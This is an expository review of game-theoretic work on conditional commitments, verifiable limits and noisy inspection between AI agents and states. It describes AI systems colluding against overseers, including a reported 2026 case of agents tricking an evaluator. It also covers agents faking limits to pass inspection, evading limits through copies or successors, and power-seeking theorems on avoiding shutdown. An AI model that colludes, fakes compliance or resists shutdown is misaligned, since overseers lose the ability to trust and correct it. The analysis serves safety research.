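Conditional commitments make other outcomes possible besides mutual cooperation. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarises two folk theorems about these outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In work published in 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet extended the result to commitment devices in general and to strategies that players coordinate through a shared random signal.

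The construction resembles the copy program. The players settle on a target outcome, and each submits a device that plays its part if the other devices are the expected ones. If one player submits anything else, the other devices hold that player to the lowest payoff they can. No player gains by deviating, because the target gives it at least that much. Deng and Conitzer have a similar theorem for disarmament games, but players in those games may need many small steps to approach the target, while a conditional commitment reaches it at once. Kalai and colleagues also let players decide whether to reveal their devices.

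The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players might aim for an outcome where the agent always cooperates and the partner defects half the time. The agent then averages 1.5 and the partner 4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so neither has a reason to deviate. Conditional commitments thus remove the problem of trust by letting both sides enforce a deal, but the two sides still have to bargain over which deal to make.

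### Revealing private information on conditions

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers players who have secrets. In its main example, two countries are close to war over territory. The first offers a division without knowing whether the second has a strong army. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, war breaks out whenever the second has one. The second country could prevent this by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn where its weak point is, and the first country could then attack it. So the second country keeps them out, even though both countries would prefer a settlement to a war.

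DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make commitments about what they disclose as well as how they act. The second country can bind itself to open its bases only if the first has bound itself to a settlement that leaves the weak point alone. Otherwise, the first country learns nothing. They prove that players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them, whatever its secret, at least what it would get if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets. In earlier work by Françoise Forges (2013), players could not disclose their secrets this way, so they could reach only outcomes where nobody could gain by lying about a secret. In some bargaining problems, that condition rules out every efficient deal.

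They also build a working program by extending Oesterheld's. Each copy discloses its information and cooperates if simulation shows that the others do the same, and a shared random signal determines when all copies cooperate unconditionally. A deviator can gain from those unconditional moves, but if their probability is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

A partner still has to confirm that the code it reads is the code that will run. If the code contains the secrets, showing it would also reveal them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment. The copies could inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow, and the environment would delete its contents if either copy tried to leak more. DiGiovanni and Clifton say no current AI system or human institution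 has the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires.

### What a conditional program gives up

A program that cooperates on conditions defects against partners that don't meet them, but never against partners that do. An agent that runs such a program has therefore given up the option of exploiting a partner that has bound itself in the same way.

Unlike an agent that gives up defection altogether, a conditional program can still defect to protect itself. Against a matching partner, it loses only a payoff of 5 that it couldn't have had anyway, since the partner would never have cooperated with a program built to exploit it. An agent that would refuse to give up defection altogether might therefore willingly accept a conditional commitment. The exception is when the partner cooperates with everyone, because the proof-based and simulating programs then cooperate even though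 they could easily gain more by defecting.

However, a conditional program is harder to verify than the loss of an ability, where the partner only needs to establish that the ability is absent. The partner has to work out how the program will respond to the partner's own program. It also has to know that the designer can't replace the program later, and that the agent has no other way to act, such as through the proxy agents Omohundro described. The models assume all of this. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creator's control, come closest in practice, since anyone can read them and nobody can withdraw them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could even be written prompts that language models interpret, though a prompt constrains a model's behaviour much less tightly than code constrains a computer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond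 and colleagues, 2025) reports that mutual transparency between programs had found no practical application as of early 2025.

### Threats and the advantage of committing first

Everything that makes a conditional promise credible also makes a conditional threat credible. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) illustrate this with a game in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* The first player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The second player then decides whether to start a nuclear war that would destroy them both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would start such a war over it. But if the second player can first install a program that launches automatically unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over. The second player gets the coin by giving up the option not to launch, and the program never has to launch.

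This is the same kind of self-limitation that earned trust in the first section, but here it serves extortion. Hammond and colleagues call commitment "dual-use" for this reason. They note that ransomware would work better if the hacker could commit to restoring the victim's data after payment, since victims would then have more reason to pay. AI-controlled weapons could make threats credible even when the demands are complicated. An agent might also use commitments to push its risks and costs onto others.

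The order of commitment matters too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can gain an advantage if it publishes its program before its partner chooses one. Its program might cooperate half the time with a partner that always cooperates, and defect against everyone else. The partner averages 1.5 if it always cooperates and gets at most 1 otherwise, so it cooperates, and the agent averages 4. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar case in which two drivers head straight for each other, and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to force the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Players who know that the first commitment wins have a reason to hurry, and Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race" in which several players bind themselves to demands that can't all be met.

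One party can even commit to punishing another for making a commitment. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter orders retaliation. Because the enemy committed first, ordering retaliation would bring on the attack it was meant to deter.

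Automatic threats are also dangerous when something goes wrong. The Soviet system Dead Hand was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues point out that people would have had little chance to stop it once it was triggered. Putting a human in charge of the final decision would reduce that risk but weaken the commitment, since others might expect the human to back down. This gives the players who most want to be believed the most reason to remove the human.

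One reply is to allow only commitments that leave nobody worse off than they would be without any. The copy program passes this test, because a partner that refuses to match it ends up with mutual defection, as it would have anyway. The nuclear threat fails, because the owner loses a coin. The program that cooperates half the time also passes, though few people would call it fair. The test separates hard bargaining from extortion, but somebody would have to enforce it and decide what would have happened without commitments.

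*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proposes an approach that players might adopt without enforcement. It builds on safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Sauerberg and Oesterheld applied to disarmament. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their clients. The first client gets 3 from the first slot and 1 from the second, while the other client gets 1 from the first and 3 from the second. A third slot gives each client 1, and both get 0 if the assistants fail to agree. If both assistants insist on their clients' favourite slots, each expecting the other to give way, no meeting takes place.

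DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step for renegotiation. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the original instructions. In the example, the two assistants could replace a failed meeting with the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, provided the other side doesn't punish willingness to renegotiate, each player would always be at least as willing to submit some program with this step as one without it. Under similar assumptions, each player can also count on getting at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which here is 1. A player loses no bargaining power by agreeing to that minimum, because no efficient deal would have given it less.

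This makes failed threats less destructive but doesn't stop anyone from making them. The improvement is measured against what the original programs would have done, and those programs may already contain a threat. In the coin game, some efficient outcomes leave the owner without the coin, so the guaranteed minimum protects the owner from nuclear war but not from losing the coin.

Landis and Schwartzbach look for protection in the design of the game. They call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players gain the power to commit, in any order. Of two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until goods arrive, only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can install a program that forces the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit. Testing for resilience is easy for two-player games where each player sees every earlier move,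 but in general it is computationally intractable. A game that is resilient when many players can commit remains so when fewer can, so a designer needs to check only the case where the most players can commit.

Hammond and colleagues would also restrict where AI systems may make binding commitments, especially by keeping them out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Elsewhere they favour commitments that the parties can renegotiate when circumstances change, and methods of building trust that are harder to turn into threats, such as giving each AI agent a lasting identity so that it can earn a reputation. An agent could still become known for carrying out its threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so each time and escape punishment afterwards.

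## What happens when the inspection is imperfect or costly

In the models so far, players see each other's limits or code without error or effort. Real checks are sometimes wrong, and they take effort. In the trust game, the partner relies on the agent whenever it thinks the limit has at least a one-third chance of being real. That calculation took the partner's belief as given, so it doesn't show that the game leaves room for mistaken checks. The belief depends on what the agent is likely to do, which depends on how the agent expects the partner to respond to the check.

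### How a small error can remove the benefit of commitment

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) examined games in which one player gains by moving first because the other sees the move. He found that "even a slight amount of noise" in what the second player sees eliminates the gain. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's leader-follower example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

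| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Left | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays Right | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more by playing Right than by playing Left. The follower does best by matching the leader's move. If they move at the same time, both therefore play Right, and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays Left, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

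Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader will play Left treats any sighting of Right as a mistake and plays Left anyway. The leader can then play Right and get 6, so both playing Left is not an equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain of Right, it plays Right even when it sees Left, so the leader has no reason to play Left. Both therefore play Right, as they would if the follower could not see the leader's move at all.

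Bagwell's result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises. If the second player observes the first player's action with any amount of noise, these equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as when the players move simultaneously. This holds provided the second player has a single best reply to each action and any signal can follow any action.

The same reasoning applies to the trust game. Suppose a pass-or-fail check for the limit is wrong 5% of the time. If the partner is certain that the agent has adopted the limit, it will treat any fail as an error and rely on the agent anyway. The agent can then get 5 instead of 3 by secretly keeping the ability to exploit its partner. If the partner is certain that the agent has kept the ability, it will treat any pass as an error, so the agent gains nothing by giving the ability up. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the partner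 never relies on the agent and both get 1.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace the problem to the partner's certainty. In equilibrium, players predict each other's strategies correctly, so if the agent's strategy is one definite choice, the partner already knows that choice and has nothing to learn from the check.

### Keeping the partner unsure

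Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, where players randomise, that is close to full commitment when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for a very similar game, and these also fit Bagwell's example. The formulas imply that with a 1% error rate, the leader plays Left 99% of the time and averages about 4.99, compared with 5 if the follower saw its move perfectly. Turocy calculated that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

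A similar equilibrium exists in the trust game. Let the check err with probability e in either direction, with e below one third, and suppose the limit costs the agent nothing in its other dealings. The agent adopts the limit with probability x. The partner always relies on the agent after a pass, and does so with probability r after a fail. Each player will randomise only if its two options are worth the same to it, and this determines x and r:

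1. After a fail, the partner is indifferent when the limit has exactly a one-third chance of being real. An agent with the limit fails with overall probability xe, and an agent without it fails with overall probability (1 − x)(1 − e). The first must be half the second, which gives x = (1 − e)/(1 + e).
2. When the partner relies on it, an agent with the limit gets 2 more than it would without trust. This happens with probability 1 − e + er. An agent without the limit gets 4 more, with probability e + (1 − e)r. Setting 2(1 − e + er) equal to 4(e + (1 − e)r) gives r = (1 − 3e)/(2 − 3e).

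| Error rate of the check | Agent adopts the limit | Partner relies after a fail | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 49% | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| 5% | 90% | 46% | 2.95 | 2.71 |
| 20% | 67% | 29% | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 54% | 9% | 2.45 | 1.62 |

The payoffs here are invented, so these numbers only illustrate the argument. In this example, a check with a 5% error rate can preserve nearly all of the agent's gain from the limit. The partner loses more, because the agent still has the ability about one time in ten and the check sometimes misses it.

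This equilibrium disappears when the error rate is above one third, because the agent would then do better to keep the ability and hope for a mistaken pass, even if the partner refused after every fail. The more the agent stands to gain from exploitation, the more accurate the check must be. If exploitation were worth 41 to the agent instead of 5, the error rate would have to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

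The no-trust equilibrium also remains. If the partner never relies on the agent, the agent gains nothing from adopting the limit, and if the agent almost never adopts it, the partner is right to ignore a passed inspection. Game theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Under Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria, players in Bagwell's game reach the one close to full commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite Oechssler and Schlag (2000), who found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they considered led to the outcome without commitment. In Huck and Müller's laboratory study, experienced players ended up close to full commitment.

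Results are similar with more than two players. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) find that a pure equilibrium of the game with perfect observation may not survive even tiny errors in observation. But for almost all payoffs, if the errors are small, players can still come close to at least one of the outcomes they could reach with perfect observation.

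### Uncertainty about what the agent wants

An agent doesn't have to decide at random whether to give up an ability if its partner is unsure about it for some other reason. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies a first player who knows something about its own situation that the second player doesn't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that this private information can restore the value of commitment without randomising, because different kinds of first player make different choices and the signal helps the second player tell them apart.

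In the trust game, suppose that one agent in ten never gives up the ability because it is so useful elsewhere, that all the others adopt the limit, and that the partner can't tell which agents are which. If the check errs 5% of the time, 4.5% of all checks fail an agent that has the limit, and 9.5% fail an agent that doesn't. After a fail, the chance that the limit is real is about 32%, just under one third, so the partner refuses. After a pass, it relies on the agent. The other agents get 2.9 on average with the limit and 1.2 without it, so they have a clear reason to adopt it.

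Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real partners are always at least slightly unsure about how rational others are, what they want or what they believe, which would make Bagwell's result fragile. Their premise seems right for AI systems, since nobody can yet predict these systems' choices with certainty. But a little doubt may not be enough to make a partner take a failed check seriously. If only one agent in a hundred insisted on keeping the ability and all the others adopted the limit, a partner with the same check would still dismiss a fail as an error. The partner would have reason to take a fail seriously only if some of the others kept the ability too.

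### When looking costs something

A perfectly accurate check can also fail to support commitment if the partner has to pay for it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a model by Várdy (2004) in which the second player can pay a fee to see the first player's move exactly. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, commitment has no value, however small the fee. If the partner is certain that the agent has adopted the limit, it won't pay to check, and if the agent knows the partner won't check, it will keep the ability it was supposed to give up.

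When the fee is low enough, Várdy's model also has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. In the trust game with an inspection fee of 0.05, the agent adopts the limit 95% of the time. The partner inspects half the time and relies on the agent without inspecting the other half. An agent with the limit always gets 3. An agent without it gets 1 if the partner inspects and 5 if not, which also averages 3. The partner averages 2.85 whether or not it inspects, because the fee equals what it expects to save by avoiding exploitation. The equilibrium with no trust and no inspection also still exists.

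*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic result for many standard games, including competition between firms over quantities or prices. If looking has even a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the second player could not look at all. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain why these games have no mixed equilibrium that restores the value of commitment. The first player chooses from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, and under certain technical conditions has no reason to randomise. This result could matter for limits that come in degrees, such as how much computing power an agent gives up.

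Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. In one of their models, quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. The second player therefore can't be sure what the first has done without looking, which makes inspection useful. Low-cost inspection may therefore work better between players who make mistakes than between fully rational ones.

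A partner can also solve the problem by giving up some of its freedom. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that commitment can keep its value if the second player can't choose whether to look. In their example, the first player commits fully if the second is at least 75% likely to see its move, and doesn't commit at all if the probability is below two thirds. In the trust game, the partner could bind itself to inspect slightly more than half of its dealings, chosen at random. The agent would then always adopt the limit, since exploitation would succeed too rarely to be worthwhile. It would still get 3, and the partner would get about 2.97 instead of 2.85. The rule would also eliminate the no-trust equilibrium, because the agent would gain from having the limit whenever the partner inspected.

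A rule can also help when the check makes mistakes. Suppose the error rate is 5% and the partner binds itself to rely on the agent after every pass and refuse after every fail. The agent then always adopts the limit, and both average 2.90. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the partner gains 0.19 and the agent loses about 0.05. But because the agent always adopts the limit, the partner knows that every fail is an error and would like to make an exception. If the agent expects exceptions, it can no longer be counted on to adopt the limit. The partner's rule therefore has to be credible as well, perhaps because an outside inspector applies it.

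### Knowing part of another program

Partners of AI systems may also have reliable but incomplete information. For example, a company might let others put questions to its model without showing them the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of programs that read each other's code to such cases. Instead of its partner's code, each program receives a belief, a list of the programs the partner might have submitted with a probability for each. A designer decides how precisely the belief identifies the actual program. Exact identification is equivalent to letting the programs read each other's code. If the belief is the same whatever the partner submits, the programs learn nothing and the players are back in the original game.

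Duclaux and colleagues prove that inspecting programs doesn't change a game's pure equilibrium outcomes if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the partner but takes any action the player likes. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then impossible in a pure equilibrium. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness if, as with simulation, the program can tell the tests from real use.

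The noise in this model differs from Bagwell's. A given program always produces the same belief, and the partner's program responds to that belief by a fixed rule, so it can't ignore unwelcome information on the grounds that it is already certain what the other player has done. The model therefore shows what partial knowledge can achieve when players are already bound to a way of responding to it.

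The experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players choose from eight programs. Two each have a fixed action, four decide by simulating how the partner would treat other programs, and two search for proofs. Of the last two, one defects unless it can prove that the partner will cooperate, and the other cooperates unless it can prove that the partner will defect.

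Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues answer the question for programs with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the program that demands proof of cooperation, so it must be the one that defects. A computer checked all the proofs in the paper.

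When a program has only partial information about its partner, it works out what it would do against each program the partner might be. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. Duclaux and colleagues call this threshold "caution". They measure transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.5 provides as much information as one and a half questions on average. They blur the information by making a program hard to tell apart either from programs that behave similarly or from programs with similar code.

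For each combination of caution and transparency, they calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At each caution level from 0.5 up, full cooperation became possible at a certain level of transparency and stayed possible at every higher one:

| Caution | Transparency needed when similar behaviour blurs identity | Transparency needed when similar code blurs identity |
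|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and similar behaviour blurring identity, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Averaged over the six caution levels, the rate of mutual cooperation is one sixth at a transparency of 0.2, two thirds at 0.5 and five sixths at 0.7, and it reaches 1 only at full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations settle on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, but no simulated population ends there once full cooperation is also an equilibrium.

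The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they come from eight small programs that share one caution level in each run. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved mathematical problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not shown that more transparency always helps, even in their own framework, and they acknowledge a large gap between these programs and language models.

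### Cooperation against the overseer

Duclaux and colleagues present the rise in cooperation mainly as a warning. Some oversight methods have AI systems check one another. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's errors. In other methods, one system monitors another's work. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both would rather that neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and it harms the people who rely on the systems' reports.

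According to reports, OpenAI's agents worked together in 2026 to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident shows that agents can cooperate against the purpose of a test, but the model doesn't establish that they did so because they knew each other's workings.

The warning complicates the case for verifiable limits. If two companies' agents can check each other's code, they can make deals that would otherwise be too risky, but they may also be able to rely on each other's silence. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control what agents can learn about one another. An overseer could inspect both agents without letting them inspect each other, though this would also prevent the useful deals. Withholding the code may not be enough to stop agents from cooperating. In the experiments, programs with a caution of 0.5 cooperated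 fully after learning only 7% to 14% of the information about their partner's identity, and two copies of the same model may start with much more.

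## Arguments about whether a capable agent would accept a lasting limit

In the trust game, the agent loses nothing by giving up the ability to exploit its partner, but most real abilities have other uses. A system that gives up internet access to reassure a bank can no longer look things up for anyone else. Whether it would accept the limit depends on how useful the ability is elsewhere and whether it could earn the same trust by pretending to give the ability up.

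### What a limit can buy

The simplest gain from accepting a limit is a deal that the partner would otherwise refuse, as in Bostrom's case of an agent that changes its goals. Access can be worth more than any single deal. For example, a hospital might open its patient records to a system that has no means of sending data out of the building. The system gives up that option but can now use the records, so it may end up able to achieve more than before.

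A limit may also prevent an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that rival states might attack the United States while they still could, if they believed it was about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The United States would then have a selfish reason to show that it would not, or could not, use AI against them. Rivals would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and what the United States would do with it, so partial reassurance may be enough to make war look like the worse risk. An AI system that people could still shut down would be in a similar position if they feared what it might become.

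Offering a limit can backfire, because it shows that there is something to limit. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to conclude that such weapons are on the way.

### Why an agent might refuse

An agent can't foresee everything it will face, so an option with no present use may become valuable later. The agent loses most by giving up abilities that help it gain other abilities. Bostrom argues that an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value improvements to its own intelligence very highly. Few partners could offer such an agent enough to make up for losing those improvements.

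A stronger agent also needs partners less. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals could settle matters without anyone's agreement. He warns that an agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goals would stop as soon as it expected to do better otherwise. So others should obtain a limit while the agent still needs them, and the limit has to hold after it no longer does. Bostrom allows that a limit could hold this way, since he lists an earlier binding commitment among the reasons an agent without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped.

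Patell and Guest doubt that penalties would remain effective. A sum that deters a country today might be trivial once AI has made that country far richer. The country's aims may also change, as its leaders change or as domination starts to look achievable. True inability avoids both problems for as long as it lasts.

An agent might also fake the limit. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, because it needs time to grow strong enough to attack them. It would therefore accept any upfront sacrifice that a peaceful state would accept, so rivals could learn nothing about its intentions from the sacrifice. Giving up the means of attack is different, because an aggressive state that did so could no longer launch the attack it was planning. It would have to pretend to give them up, and the pretence would have to survive inspection.

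### Putting a price on the lost option

The trust game can turn these arguments into a calculation. Each deal the agent gets because of the limit adds 2 to its payoff, since it receives 3 instead of 1. Let L be what the lost option would have been worth, on average, in the agent's other dealings. Over n such deals, the agent gains from the limit if 2n is greater than L. If L is 4, the agent breaks even after two deals and comes out ahead from the third.

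Accepting a limit can become worthwhile when a rival might attack out of fear. If the agent would lose 40 in an attack, and the limit makes an attack ten percentage points less likely, that reduction alone is worth 4 to the agent. This is enough to make up for the lost option, even without any gains from deals.

The gain of 2 depends on partners refusing every deal without the limit. If they would have relied on the agent half the time anyway, an agent without the limit would get 5 in half its deals and 1 in the rest. That averages 3, the same as with the limit, so an agent has little reason to bind itself when its partners are this careless.

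Now suppose the agent can fake the limit in a single deal. A real limit always passes inspection, and a fake one passes with probability f. The partner relies on the agent after a pass and refuses after a fail. A real limit gives the agent 3. A fake one gives it 5 with probability f and 1 otherwise, and the agent also keeps the option worth L, for an average of 1 + 4f + L. The agent does better with a real limit when f is below (2 − L)/4.

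If the ability has no other use, the agent prefers the real limit as long as a fake would pass inspection less than half the time. If L is 1, the agent prefers the real limit only if a fake would pass less than a quarter of the time. Once L reaches 2, no inspection can make the real limit the better choice, because the agent does at least as well by openly keeping the ability and going without the deal.

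These thresholds depend on several assumptions:

- **Real limits always pass.** If they passed only 90% of the time, the threshold at L = 0 would fall from 50% to 45%. Partners might also stop trusting the result, as they do in the models of noisy inspection.
- **The partner relies on every pass.** It has reason to do so only if fakes are rare enough that a pass leaves at least a one-third chance that the limit is real.
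- **A failed fake costs the agent only the deal.** With an additional fine of 2, the threshold at L = 1 would rise from one quarter to one half.
- **There is only one deal.** With more deals at stake, faking becomes riskier.

Now suppose there are further deals, but the partner inspects only once, at the start. An agent with a fake limit gets no deals if the fake fails inspection. If it passes, the agent behaves well until the last deal and then exploits the partner. The agent does better with the real limit when f, the fake's chance of passing, is below (2n − L)/(2n + 2). The table gives this threshold.

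| Number of deals | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | Never prefers it |
| 3 | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 86% | 73% |

With ten deals at stake, even a rather poor inspection is enough, assuming that exploitation is still worth only 5 at the end. If the agent expected to grow so powerful that exploiting its partner in the tenth deal would bring it 1,000, the threshold at L = 0 would fall from 91% to about 2%. Such an agent is like Patell and Guest's aggressive state, which waits until it is strong. The prospect of many future deals gives an agent a reason to be honest, but for very capable agents the prospect of one enormous gain from faking may well matter more.

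These arguments all apply to an agent that calculates correctly and cares only about the payoffs described. Experiments are needed to learn how people and AI systems actually choose.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Some formal results seem to show that a capable agent would refuse any limit. The best known come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and the probability of each next state depends, by a fixed rule, on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

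Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose one action shuts the agent down for good, and another keeps it running and lets it settle in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, and in four of them the highest reward is in a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in those four cases. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Under certain conditions, if one action leads to all the options that another does (apart from a relabelling of the states) and to others as well, it is optimal at least as often.

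Turner and colleagues' model has only one agent and, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, nobody looks at what the agent could do before deciding how to treat it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

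The fixed rule can include a partner's reaction. Suppose an agent that keeps an ability can reach two final states, while one that gives it up can reach four others because a partner now trusts it. If all six have different rewards, the highest is among the four in two thirds of the possible arrangements, so the same kind of counting now favours the limit. Which choice it favours depends on how partners respond, which the theorems take as given, so they neither support nor refute the idea that an agent would limit itself in front of observers.

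Counting states is also a questionable way to predict an agent's behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. But if a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. The same objection applies to the example with the trusting partner.

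Thorstad adds that an agent might not pursue everything that would be useful to it. He could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with similar scruples might accept a limit that, by the calculation above, it should refuse. He also reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

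*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that is useful for a wide range of goals can rank every set of options. An agent choosing between keeping an ability and gaining a partner's trust may face options that can't be ranked this way, since each makes possible some things the other doesn't.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the theorems from optimal behaviour to goals that a system learns in training, and found that such a system would still be likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But it also notes Turner's own argument that trained systems don't optimise reward, which makes it uncertain how far any of these results describe real systems.

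The other line of work considers several agents. Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, defines a player's power as the best it could do on average, given what the other players are doing. He shows that in games where the total payoff is fixed, the players' combined power is lowest when everyone plays as well as possible. One player can then gain power only if others lose it. The trust game is not such a game, because its total payoff is 2, 6 or 5, depending on the outcome.

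More importantly, this definition holds the other players' strategies fixed. In the trust game, it therefore leaves out the partner's change of mind, so losing the ability to exploit never increases the agent's power on this measure. In a discussion of the work, Turner agreed that a driver gains a kind of power by convincing the other driver that he will tear off his steering wheel, but said this was outside the work's scope. POWERplay, software Harris released in 2022, measures power in small simulated worlds with more than one agent. Its experiments with a human and an AI fix the human's behaviour before the AI learns, so the human can't respond to what the AI has given up in those experiments either.

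### Copies, successors and hired help

A limit on one system may leave the ability available elsewhere. Patell and Guest note that rivals would have to check every American AI system they knew about and make sure there were no others. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

An agent could get around a limit by copying itself, then letting a partner remove an ability from one copy while another copy with the same goals kept it. Bostrom observes that software agents can duplicate themselves exactly, so they may care little about preserving any particular copy.

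Tools and inventions are harder to control. A system that can't attack anyone might still do research that lets its owner build new weapons. The system might also help build a successor that lacks the limit. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help build only successors with the same limit and the same rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult. It would also be risky, because developers might be unable to correct a faulty system, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

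An agent could also hire someone to do what it no longer can. The limit is then only a penalty, and the agent still gains by exploiting its partner if the help costs less than 2.

A partner should therefore be a little suspicious of an agent that readily gives up an ability, because the agent may have no use for the ability or may know how to get it back. Extending the limit to copies, successors and helpers makes it more reassuring but also requires the agent to give up more. Patell and Guest point out that preventing every invention with a threatening use might stop AI systems from doing a lot of beneficial research.

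### Permanent, temporary and jointly reversible limits

A permanent limit protects the partner most, but it also disadvantages the agent most, because the agent will still lack the ability if circumstances change and nobody wants the limit any longer.

An agent gives up less if the limit has an end date. If an ability worth 4 would have been equally useful in each of the next ten years, giving it up for five loses the agent 2, and the agent comes out ahead from the second deal instead of the third. A temporary limit works well for a deal that ends before the limit does, but badly if the partner hands over something lasting, such as a secret that the agent could misuse after the limit ends.

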